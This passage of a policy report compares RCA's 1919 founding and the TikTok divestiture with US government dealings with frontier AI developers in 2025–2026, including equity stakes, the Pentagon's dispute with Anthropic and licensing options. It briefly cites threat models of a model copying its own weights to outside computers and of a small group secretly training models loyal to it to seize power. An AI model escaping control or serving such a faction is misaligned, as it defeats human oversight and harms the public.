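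The remaining 35.1 percent belongs to eight other investors, including Michael Dell's family office. Many of them have ties to existing ByteDance investors. An internal TikTok memo from before the closing, reported by TechInformed, assigned 30.1 percent of the company to affiliates of those investors. ByteDance is still the largest single shareholder, according to Yicai Global's *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake*.

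ByteDance's 19.9 percent stake is just small enough to satisfy the TikTok law. Radio law lets foreigners hold up to and including 20 percent, but the TikTok law requires the combined stake of investors from adversary countries to be below 20 percent. If other such investors had together held even 0.1 percent of the new company, the total would have reached that threshold.

The TikTok venture does not need a broadcast license, but the table shows how the radio rules would apply to its ownership. MGX's stake counts under those rules because they cover all foreigners. The total of 34.9 percent is a minimum because it leaves out the share bought by the French investor Xavier Niel's firm.

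| Rule | Whose stakes count | Threshold | TikTok venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct limit on a radio licensee | All foreigners | More than 20% | At least 34.9%, so not eligible |
| Limit on a licensee's parent | All foreigners | More than 25% | At least 34.9%, so FCC approval needed |
| FCC disclosure rules of 2026 | Foreign adversaries | 10% or more | 19.9%, so must report |
| TikTok law | Foreign adversaries | 20% or more | 19.9%, so passes |

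The ownership figures are easier to defend than the continuing ties with ByteDance. ByteDance licenses its recommendation algorithm to the new company, and its wholly owned American businesses still run TikTok's advertising and e-commerce. Trump still accepted the deal as a qualified divestiture. Markey (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts who had opposed the law, argued in a letter to the new company's chief executive that the license was exactly the kind of relationship Congress had meant to end.

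The new company says it will retrain the algorithm on American users' data, keep it in Oracle's cloud, and check the source code with Oracle's help. Markey doubted that the checks would work. TikTok had about two billion lines of code, and a Justice Department official had cited an Oracle estimate that reviewing them would take three years. If ByteDance sent an urgent security update with harmful code hidden in it, the company would have to either install it unchecked or leave users exposed.

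Much of this resembles Project Texas, ByteDance's 2023 proposal to store Americans' data in the United States, set up an independent board and let American officials examine the code. Fortune (2026) identifies ownership as the main difference. Congress had found Project Texas inadequate, so the case for the final deal depends heavily on how much ByteDance's smaller stake changes.

The change in ownership probably matters, because the new company's directors now answer mostly to shareholders other than ByteDance. But the company still depends on ByteDance's technology. General Electric's purchase of British Marconi's shares in 1919 had a similar limitation, because RCA still needed British Marconi's stations at the other end of the circuit.

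## The US government and the AI companies, 2025–2026

Private companies build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The main American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google; and Elon Musk's xAI. In 2025 and 2026, President Donald Trump's administration pressured some of them, using methods that ranged from actions with clear legal authority to little more than requests.

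### Federal shareholdings

In August 2025 the government took 433 million shares in the chipmaker Intel. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that the 9.9 percent stake made the government Intel's largest shareholder. Much of the $8.9 billion price was money the government had already promised Intel in grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat and would vote with the board on most matters.

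A July article in Fortune (2026) reports that the government received only about two-thirds of its Intel shares at closing. It will receive the rest as Intel meets milestones in a Pentagon chip program. The deal also removed conditions attached to an earlier $2.2 billion grant, which had given the government the right to reclaim money or share in the resulting profits.

Many other purchases followed. Lincicome (2026), in *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism*, counted permanent stakes in 12 private firms in February 2026, and Klaassen counted 40 that November. The Council on Foreign Relations' tracker, *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, listed 30 deals announced by July, totaling $26.7 billion. The companies are in fields such as chips, critical minerals, quantum computers and nuclear energy.

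Congress did not vote on these stakes, as the Cato Institute's *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* points out. Cato, a libertarian think tank that opposes the policy, also argues that the administration made some companies give up shares to get a permit or subsidy.

### The proposal for stakes in AI companies

On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes one version, in which OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, wanted to go further.

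Trump presented the idea mainly as a way to share the profits. "It would make 'em rich," he said of the American people (Hale 2026).

OpenAI was receptive. In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that each leading AI company give 5 percent of its equity to US sovereign funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI hoped to ease political pressure over the risks of its models and over who would share in the industry's profits, according to *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* (Wang, 2026).

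PYMNTS reported on July 6, 2026, that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company (*Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*).

As of early December, there was no public sign that any of these companies had given or sold shares to the government. A 5 percent stake would bring few votes in any case. AT&T owned about twice that share of RCA and still had only a minority voice on its board.

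### The Pentagon's demand

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Judge Rita Lin describes the background in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

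Anthropic's terms had always prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind.

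On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (now titled Secretary of War) gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private production for national defense, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

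These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Hegseth carried out only the first. There is no public sign that the Trump administration has used the Defense Production Act against an AI developer. (President Biden had used it in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025.)

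Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

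### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so two courts heard the dispute. Anthropic (2026) explains the difference between them in its brief to the appeals court in Washington.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Exclusion under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
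| First ruling | Suspended the designation, March 26 | Refused to suspend the exclusion, April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, September 25 |
| Next step | Government appealed the March ruling | Anthropic asked for a rehearing, October 13 |

Lin ruled for Anthropic on three grounds, any of which would have been enough, according to the law firm Jones Walker. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a hearing before imposing the penalty, and gone beyond what the procurement law allowed. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract after the ban, and that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. She thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

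Judge Gregory Katsas reached the opposite result in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Anthropic admitted that it built restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A recent dispute over an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

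The two judges disagreed partly about how much control Anthropic had. Lin found that it could not technically enforce its contract with the Pentagon or see how the Pentagon used Claude. In one incident the government cited, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. But Katsas had a reasonable point about reliability, because training can make a model refuse a request long after the company has handed it over, even without remote access.

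It is less clear that the law was meant to cover openly stated restrictions. Section 4713 covers the risk that someone will "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. If an openly stated restriction counts as manipulation, most suppliers of AI models could face the same treatment.

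The government's lawyers had also defended a much narrower ban than Hegseth announced. They told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under the § 3252 designation, contractors could even use it as a general tool to write software for a military system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley.

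Together, the rulings let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them, but do not let it punish Anthropic more widely. Even Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, MeriTalk reports. By November 20, the D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear it, because the full court has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

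### The pause in cryptography research

While the Pentagon was trying to remove Claude from its systems, the National Security Agency (NSA), another part of the Defense Department, was working closely with Anthropic. The NSA makes and breaks codes for the US government. By the summer of 2026, AI companies were telling the agency that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

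The administration asked the companies to pause this work. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all did (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei is less certain that every company complied.

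In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards meant to resist quantum computers. The companies had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They were withholding their methods and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The statement did not mention a pause.

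The statement also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This seems to be a polite objection to the NSA's request, although Altman said publicly that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds.

The NSA was also considering longer-term rules under which researchers might need security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and the agency might see any important result first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A clearance rule would be particularly difficult for the companies because they employ many foreign researchers. It could prevent some non-American cryptographers from seeing their own work.

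Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, predicted that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the same research. One of Reuters's sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones, while the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. The comparison is rough, since a general lead in AI may not match a lead in code-breaking.

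VandeHei claims more broadly that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" before release. He does not name the models or the legal authority for blocking them. If he is right, the government has been reviewing some frontier models without any public rules. Wilson's censorship of the wireless stations in 1914 was also legally disputed, but he published the order.

### Federal bills and state laws

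Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI by early December 2026. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one of the more far-reaching bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to put advanced models through a federal testing program before release. It would also have officials study options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalization.

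In October 2026 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, because it let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Later that month, Bloomberg reported, Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation."

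Some states have passed AI laws without waiting for Congress. California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York and Illinois have similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. The Illinois law also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### Antitrust law and safety talks

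Competing companies that agree to slow down could break antitrust laws, even if they do so for safety reasons. Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let AI companies discuss safety together. Altman said the work did not need to wait for a waiver.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The case looks difficult to win on public statements alone, because antitrust law generally lets competitors ask the government to act. The subscribers would probably need evidence that the companies had agreed with each other to slow their own work.

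By early December there was no public sign that the government had granted the waiver. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Informal approval would offer limited protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in the oil case in 1940 that officials' approval does not shield companies unless the companies obtain it in the way Congress requires.

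### Foreign money

Foreign investors have put large sums into American AI companies. MGX, the Abu Dhabi firm that later joined the TikTok deal, invested in OpenAI in 2024. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, led the funding round of up to $40 billion that OpenAI announced in March 2025. The sovereign wealth funds of Qatar and Singapore joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025.

AI developers do not need broadcast licenses, so radio's 20 percent limit on foreign ownership does not apply to them. No similar law sets a general cap for AI. Instead, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, may review foreign investments in these companies for national security risks. CFIUS can impose conditions on a deal, and the President can block it or force the investor to sell.

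CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business. If the business has critical technology or sensitive personal data, as a frontier AI company probably does, CFIUS can also review a smaller investment that gives the foreigner a seat on the board or the right to observe it, access to important nonpublic technical information, or a say in decisions about the technology or data.

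If a foreign government's fund buys 3 percent of an AI company and receives none of these rights, CFIUS generally has no authority over the purchase. But CFIUS can review the same purchase if the company also lets the fund send an observer to board meetings. Under radio law, only the size of the fund's stake would matter.

Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary, and the committee keeps them confidential, so outsiders often cannot tell whether it has reviewed a particular investment. The government can also use a review to gain influence over a company. In June 2025 it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel only after receiving a "golden share," which lets the President veto certain decisions, such as moving the company's headquarters out of Pittsburgh.

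## Whether a state-brokered private champion could govern frontier AI

RCA was a state-brokered private champion, a privately owned company that a government helps create or favors so that it serves a national purpose. The US government could try something similar with frontier AI by helping one American company absorb or outcompete the others, then relying on that company to serve the country's interests.

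Reason's *How the Government Created RCA* compares RCA's founding with the US government's campaign to put TikTok under American owners. Nobody seems to have published a comparison with frontier AI developers, so the one here is this report's own and should not be attributed to any advocate.

The closest proposal is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). It describes an "AGI Corp" that the government helps gain a large lead, though with many more foreign shareholders than the Navy would have tolerated. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically useful mental work.) Bostrom takes no side on whether one such company would be better than several.

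Written out, the argument for an AI version of RCA needs six premises:

1. The government can keep rivals from getting something they need to build frontier AI.
2. The main danger is foreign control of the technology.
3. One company would do the job better than several.
4. The government would keep enough power over the company after setting it up.
5. Antitrust enforcers and courts would leave the arrangement alone.
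6. The technology would keep roughly its present form.

A more modest plan could do without some of these. For example, a government that only wanted to limit foreign ownership would not need a single company.

### Chips, weights and alternators

In 1919 the Navy could withhold one scarce machine, the Alexanderson alternator. Its ability to do so helped push British Marconi out of the United States, but Marconi had an alternator in Wales by 1921.

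Frontier developers need huge numbers of advanced chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. The goods that nuclear exporters agree to control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. So chips look easier to withhold than alternators were, since Marconi could have used arcs instead of alternators.

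But two of the most important suppliers are abroad. TSMC makes chips in Taiwan, and ASML makes chipmaking machines in the Netherlands. Nobody can currently replace either, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar. Hooper held up the alternator sale by telephoning a friend at General Electric, but Washington would now need help from at least two foreign governments.

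To create a champion, the government would also have to deny chips to other American companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the Defense Production Act might allow this. The President could claim so much computing capacity for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The paper adds that people dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

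A company also has to guard a trained model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. A thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place, which nobody could have done with an alternator. Using a security scale from the research organization RAND, Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop criminal gangs or the company's own disloyal employees, let alone a hostile state.

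Rivals may be able to catch up without stealing anything. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) describes open-source and Chinese competitors that are only a few months behind and give their models away. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and the lead is still only months, though it might be shorter without the restrictions. The first premise therefore holds only in part. Withholding chips can delay rivals, but a company would need more than a delay to keep a privileged position permanently.

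### Foreign owners and domestic risks

RCA's rules on citizenship and foreign votes addressed the fear that London would control American communications. The leading American AI developers are already run mostly from the United States. Foreign investors could still seek influence or technical secrets, so some limits on them make sense.

However, many of the risks that worry AI researchers don't depend on who owns the developer, and could arise even in an entirely American company. Hastings-Woodhouse describes several that could occur inside a developer before it releases a model. The developer's own staff could misuse the model. A powerful enough model might copy its weights to outside computers, or speed up AI research until people could no longer follow what it was doing.

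RCA was an early example of a domestic company causing trouble. It met the Navy's nationality tests and then refused to sell vacuum tubes to its American competitors.

Bostrom would reverse the Navy's policy and encourage rival powers to buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. Rivals with a stake in the profits would have less reason to race or to sabotage the project.

Still, China seems unlikely to rely on dividends from an American company for something it considers vital to its security. Bostrom concedes that shareholdings are not currently enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects, and claims only that they might make those projects less urgent. That claim seems right, but the US government would have to promise not to force foreign shareholders out, and after TikTok many investors would doubt the promise.

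### Patents and costs

The deadlock over the triode forced the radio companies into some kind of patent agreement, though not necessarily an exclusive one. AI has no comparable deadlock. A commenter in the online forum discussion *How unusual is the fact that there is no AI monopoly?* says that Google patented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but understands the patent to cover only a version with both an encoder, which reads text, and a decoder, which produces it. OpenAI's GPT-2 used only a decoder. A forum comment is weak evidence on patent law, but several companies openly sell similar models, which also suggests that patents have not caused a deadlock.

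Cost is a more serious reason to have one company. Belfield projected in 2024 that by 2030 the largest training run could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's, in a data center drawing as much power as a city of a million people. That would take a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, which few companies could raise.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a market with room for only a few companies still has room for more than one. Suppose it costs $50 billion to train a model and customers would pay $120 billion in total. Two companies could each train one, take in $60 billion and make a profit. If customers would pay only $80 billion, there would be room for just one. This assumes that competition leaves total spending unchanged, but two companies would probably cut prices to win customers,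 so the market would have to be somewhat larger than twice the training cost to support both.

### Racing and security

The best reason to have one company is that several may race each other, and a developer that fears losing its lead has an incentive to skimp on safety. Merging all the developers would remove the competitors.

Hadshar and Davidson agree that a single project would reduce racing within the West, but doubt it would do so by much. Teams inside the project might race one another, and regulators could slow several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

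The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the West pooled its computing power, it might build a bigger lead and be able to pause later without falling behind, when AI was passing human ability and a pause would matter most. But China might pool its own resources, or try to cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan. If a government had created the company to beat China, politicians would also find it hard to let the company stop.

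The appearance of a national champion could make this worse. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that if Washington treats frontier AI only as an asset to deny China, Beijing will take every tie between an American lab and the government as evidence of containment. The Navy's campaign against British control of wireless was milder, and Britain was an ally.

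A single project should also be easier to protect, since it would have fewer systems to defend and could work more closely with the government on security. Hadshar and Davidson reply that it would be a more tempting target. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, it would also have more employees and buildings to watch. They think the government could protect several projects well enough but admit they are not security experts.

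Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop theft by a determined state without government assistance. This is a strong case for government help, but the government could help three companies instead of one.

### Concentrated power and capture

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power. The project would have no competitor with the expertise to expose misconduct, and would not need to sell its best models to keep up with rivals. It would also work more closely with the White House, so the country would have fewer independent centers of power. In the worst case, a small group could secretly train the models to be loyal to that group and use them to seize control of the government.

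A careful founder could write limits into the project's rules, but Hadshar and Davidson say these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company that breaks its promises loses customers only if the customers can go elsewhere. Shipowners who disliked RCA's terms for tubes had few good alternatives until the Fleming patent expired.

Hadshar and Davidson call their conclusion very uncertain. It depends partly on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, is below 10 percent. Someone who put the chance at 50 percent could accept everything they say about power and still want one company, if that company really would slow down. The history of RCA doesn't help settle this, because nobody ever asked RCA to develop radio more slowly.

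The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* adds the problem of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The institute, a free-market think tank, cites the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to the federal board that controlled airline routes and prices. Kahn concluded that the airlines' influence was so entrenched that only abolishing the board would help passengers.

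Radio had a similar episode in 1945, when the FCC moved FM radio to new frequencies and gave the old ones to television, which made every existing FM receiver obsolete. Reason magazine lists RCA, which had invested heavily in television, among the companies that gained, but its correction says that CBS, DuMont, Motorola and others led the lobbying. A government can therefore favor an industry's established companies without having a single champion. Keeping several AI companies would not prevent capture, although they might disagree about what to lobby for.

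### The government's power after the deal

The Navy lost most of its influence over RCA once the company had its stations and patents. The government now has stronger legal tools, including export controls and reviews of foreign investment. Bostrom compares AI developers with defense contractors such as Lockheed Martin, which the government does not own but controls closely, partly because it is their main customer.

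AI developers have many customers besides the government, and Anthropic was willing to risk its Pentagon contract in 2026. The Pentagon could order Claude removed because other companies sold similar models. If Anthropic had been the country's only frontier developer, the threat to drop it would have been much less credible. A government that creates a champion gives up the ability to buy from another company.

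The government could try to gain influence over a private AI champion by owning shares in it. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on AI companies' stock, payable in shares, and put those shares in a public fund with voting rights and board seats, according to Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that his office valued the fund at $7 trillion (*OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*). RCA's by-laws, in contrast, gave the Navy's Admiral Bullard only a chance to speak.

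A large stake would give the government real power, but also a reason not to use it. Prospect observes that a state with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would have a strong incentive to see the companies succeed. Each strict rule could reduce the value of the public's shares.

A veto over particular decisions would be cheaper than a majority stake, and such vetoes evidently work. R Street Institute reports that the Trump administration has already used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. But officials with a similar veto over an AI company might use it to influence what its models tell people.

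### Antitrust law and new technology

RCA's partners completed their patent pool in 1921, and the Federal Trade Commission issued its complaint less than three years later. An AI champion might face one even sooner, since antitrust enforcers are already examining the generative AI market (Barnett 2026).

Bostrom suggests that the government could agree to waive antitrust enforcement for AGI Corp. A waiver from one administration would not reliably bind the next, and it would not stop private companies from suing, as five manufacturers did over RCA's tube clause. Congress could grant a firmer exemption. But antitrust suits ended RCA's exclusive patent rights, so exempting a champion from them would take away one of the public's few remedies against it.

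The technology may change as well. Short waves ended the alternator's advantage within about five years. Belfield writes that control through chips would weaken if bigger training runs stopped producing better models, programmers found methods that need less computation, or developers spread training across many smaller sites.

Some rules already depend on the amount of computation used to train a model, and a common threshold for extra scrutiny has been 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Suppose a champion had the exclusive right to train models above that threshold, and better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability each year. After three and a half years, a rival could match a model trained at the threshold with less than a tenth of the computation. The champion's exclusive right would still exist but have little practical value, much like RCA's agreements about long-wave stations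 after 1924.

### RCA's terms in an AI company's charter

The table applies RCA's main terms to an imagined American AI champion. The last two rows come from the draft agreement of May 1919, which the government never signed.

| RCA's term | AI version | What it would secure | What it would not secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Americans as directors and officers | The same | No foreign officials in charge | Loyal staff, or safe models |
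| Foreigners vote at most 20% of the stock | The same | No foreign majority at stockholders' meetings | Protection from theft, or from foreign influence through contracts and loans |
| A government representative may speak at board meetings | An official attends board meetings | Some warning of major decisions | A vote, a veto, or a right to keep attending |
| Partners exchange patents, with exclusive fields | Developers share weights and methods, and divide the market | Less duplicated work; shared safety techniques | Access for outsiders |
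| Fixed shares of orders for two manufacturers | Fixed shares of orders for two chip designers | A second supplier | Pressure on either to improve or cut prices |
| Navy approves foreign agreements (draft) | Government approves foreign partnerships | Control over who abroad gets the technology | Any control over training or use at home |
| Government may buy the long-distance business (draft) | Government may buy the frontier models | A credible threat, if Congress provides the money | A quick response in an emergency |

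None of these terms would require an AI company to test a model, report a dangerous ability or stop training. The Navy's officers were worried about a different problem, which was who would control the stations. A government that copied RCA's charter would therefore leave out most of what people now want from AI governance.

The government's seat on the board would be especially weak because, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, the technical staff working with a model would be the first to see a new danger. Hastings-Woodhouse's oversight design is for a project under direct government control, but a private champion could use much of it. Staff would report at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. They could raise objections through a protected channel. A board of technical experts, with legal authority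 from Congress, could refuse to approve the next model.

A charter would also need a rule about access, which RCA's lacked. Hadshar and Davidson suggest making a leading developer offer cheap access to models close to its best and sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computation, a measure that also counts improvements in method. The Navy could have used a similar rule for tubes and patents in 1920. For AI, the rule would increase the risk of theft, because somebody could steal the weights from any buyer.

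Bostrom's AGI Corp has other safeguards, such as frequent board meetings and shares for nonprofit organizations. But its illustrative voting rules could undermine its wide ownership. An ordinary Class A share has one vote, while a Class C share, which might go to founders, has 1,000. If the public held a million Class A shares and the founders held 1,000 Class C shares, the founders would have half the votes with about 0.1 percent of the stock. Bostrom says votes should ideally be widely spread too. The charter would have to require this, and any limit on foreign shareholders would have to apply to votes, as RCA's did.

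### Comsat and an allied project

In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, which was closer to the company the Navy had wanted. It was a private company with a mandate to build a global satellite system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph carriers held half its shares and the public held the rest. The President appointed three of its 15 directors. One of the government's aims was to prevent an AT&T monopoly.

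Comsat managed Intelsat, the international organization that owned the satellites. MacAskill and Hadshar describe how Intelsat's first voting rules let the United States lead without acting alone. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 percent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 percent from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. After a 60-day deadlock, 8.5 percent from other members was enough for some of these decisions, so the Europeans could not block those indefinitely.

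Intelsat covered the globe by 1969. The United States had agreed to renegotiate its terms, and the permanent terms of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent and took management away from Comsat. American officials had expected to lose influence and thought early control was worth that loss.

Comsat improved on RCA because its duties came from a statute and the government's directors could vote, although there were only three of them and they could be outvoted. For AI, the harder question is whether Washington would accept a shrinking share of control over something with much greater military value. MacAskill and Hadshar recognize this problem and suggest a small group of founding members. They claim only that Intelsat is a useful model for an international AGI project, not that such a project is a good idea.

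Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would begin with a pilot project and later absorb the remaining projects. Access to chips would be the main reason to join. Because allies make essential parts of the supply chain, this partnership suits current conditions better than a purely American company would. It would still concentrate power after absorbing the other projects.

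Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favors a coalition of democracies under an explicitly temporary agreement. An expiry date would be useful even for a national company. General Electric's license agreement with RCA was meant to run for 25 years, far longer than the alternator's technical lead lasted.

### Nationalization, gradual control and a public option

Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them. Public bodies like the national laboratories would take over research, and data centers would operate like water or electricity utilities. Neither company has failed, so that condition has not been met. Schneier and Sanders also say that frontier models lose their value within months and that free models are nearly as good, which makes it less clear why taxpayers should pay to keep training new ones.

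Public ownership would not guarantee public control. Bostrom notes that Vice President Harry Truman did not learn about the Manhattan Project until President Roosevelt died.

The government could also take control piece by piece. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that nationalization usually starts with measures such as equity stakes, subsidies and security vetoes, and that by this standard it has already started in AI. This is probably the best description of what Washington was doing in 2026. Officials can adjust such measures as they learn, but nobody has to defend the whole policy before Congress. The Pentagon and the National Security Agency, for instance, took opposite approaches to Anthropic.

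With a public option, the government would build its own AI alongside the private companies. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) argues for one on security grounds. A set of notes on the paper, also titled *The National Security Case for Public AI*, objects to its comparison with public utilities because a utility serves customers in one place, while AI companies compete with foreign ones that may move faster. This is a fair objection to regulating private developers like utilities, but a weaker one to a government laboratory that leaves them alone.

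The Navy's coastal stations were a kind of public option. In 1920, Congress sensibly limited their commercial business to places without adequate private service. A public AI laboratory could similarly focus on work that companies neglect, such as testing other developers' models.

### Licensing several companies

Under a licensing system, private developers would keep competing but would need permission for the riskiest steps. Belfield would start by requiring companies to notify the government before a frontier training run. Later, companies might also need approval for the run, security good enough to resist foreign spies, and independent tests before release. A company that refused to comply could lose access to advanced chips. Regulators would oversee only five to ten large companies.

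Licenses gave the government more power over radio than its place on RCA's board did. They were the basis for the 1917 takeover, and RCA nearly lost its licenses in 1931.

Writing an AI license would be harder, because regulators would have to judge what a model can do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a federal framework proposed by OpenAI and finds that its main requirements, including audits and tests for severe risks, depend on groundwork the plan does not specify. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* borrows the idea of a dedicated regulator that would set and enforce standards from the licensing debate. Without such a body, a license could become a formality that only large companies can afford.

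Licensing also does little to reduce racing unless the regulator can hold back all the companies at once. Hadshar and Davidson mention a central body that would have to approve the training of any significantly more capable model. Such a body would provide some of the benefit of a single project while leaving the government more than one supplier. It looks like a better first choice than a champion, though a government that could not regulate five companies might reasonably try regulating a single champion instead.

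### What the comparison cannot settle

RCA is one case, and even its effect on radio is uncertain. AEI's *On AI's 70th Birthday, a Warning About Excessive Regulation* has the same problem with two 1956 antitrust settlements, which made AT&T license its patents widely and made IBM offer its machines for sale as well as for lease. AEI, a think tank wary of regulation, concedes that "History does not provide control groups," so nobody can know whether the settlements slowed AI.

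A government would also have much less bargaining power over AI companies than the Navy had in 1919, so a merger would be much harder to arrange than RCA was. The Navy held American Marconi's high-power stations, while AI companies run their models in data centers that the government does not control. General Electric bought out British Marconi for about $2.2 million, whereas investors in 2026 were discussing trillion-dollar valuations for OpenAI and Anthropic.

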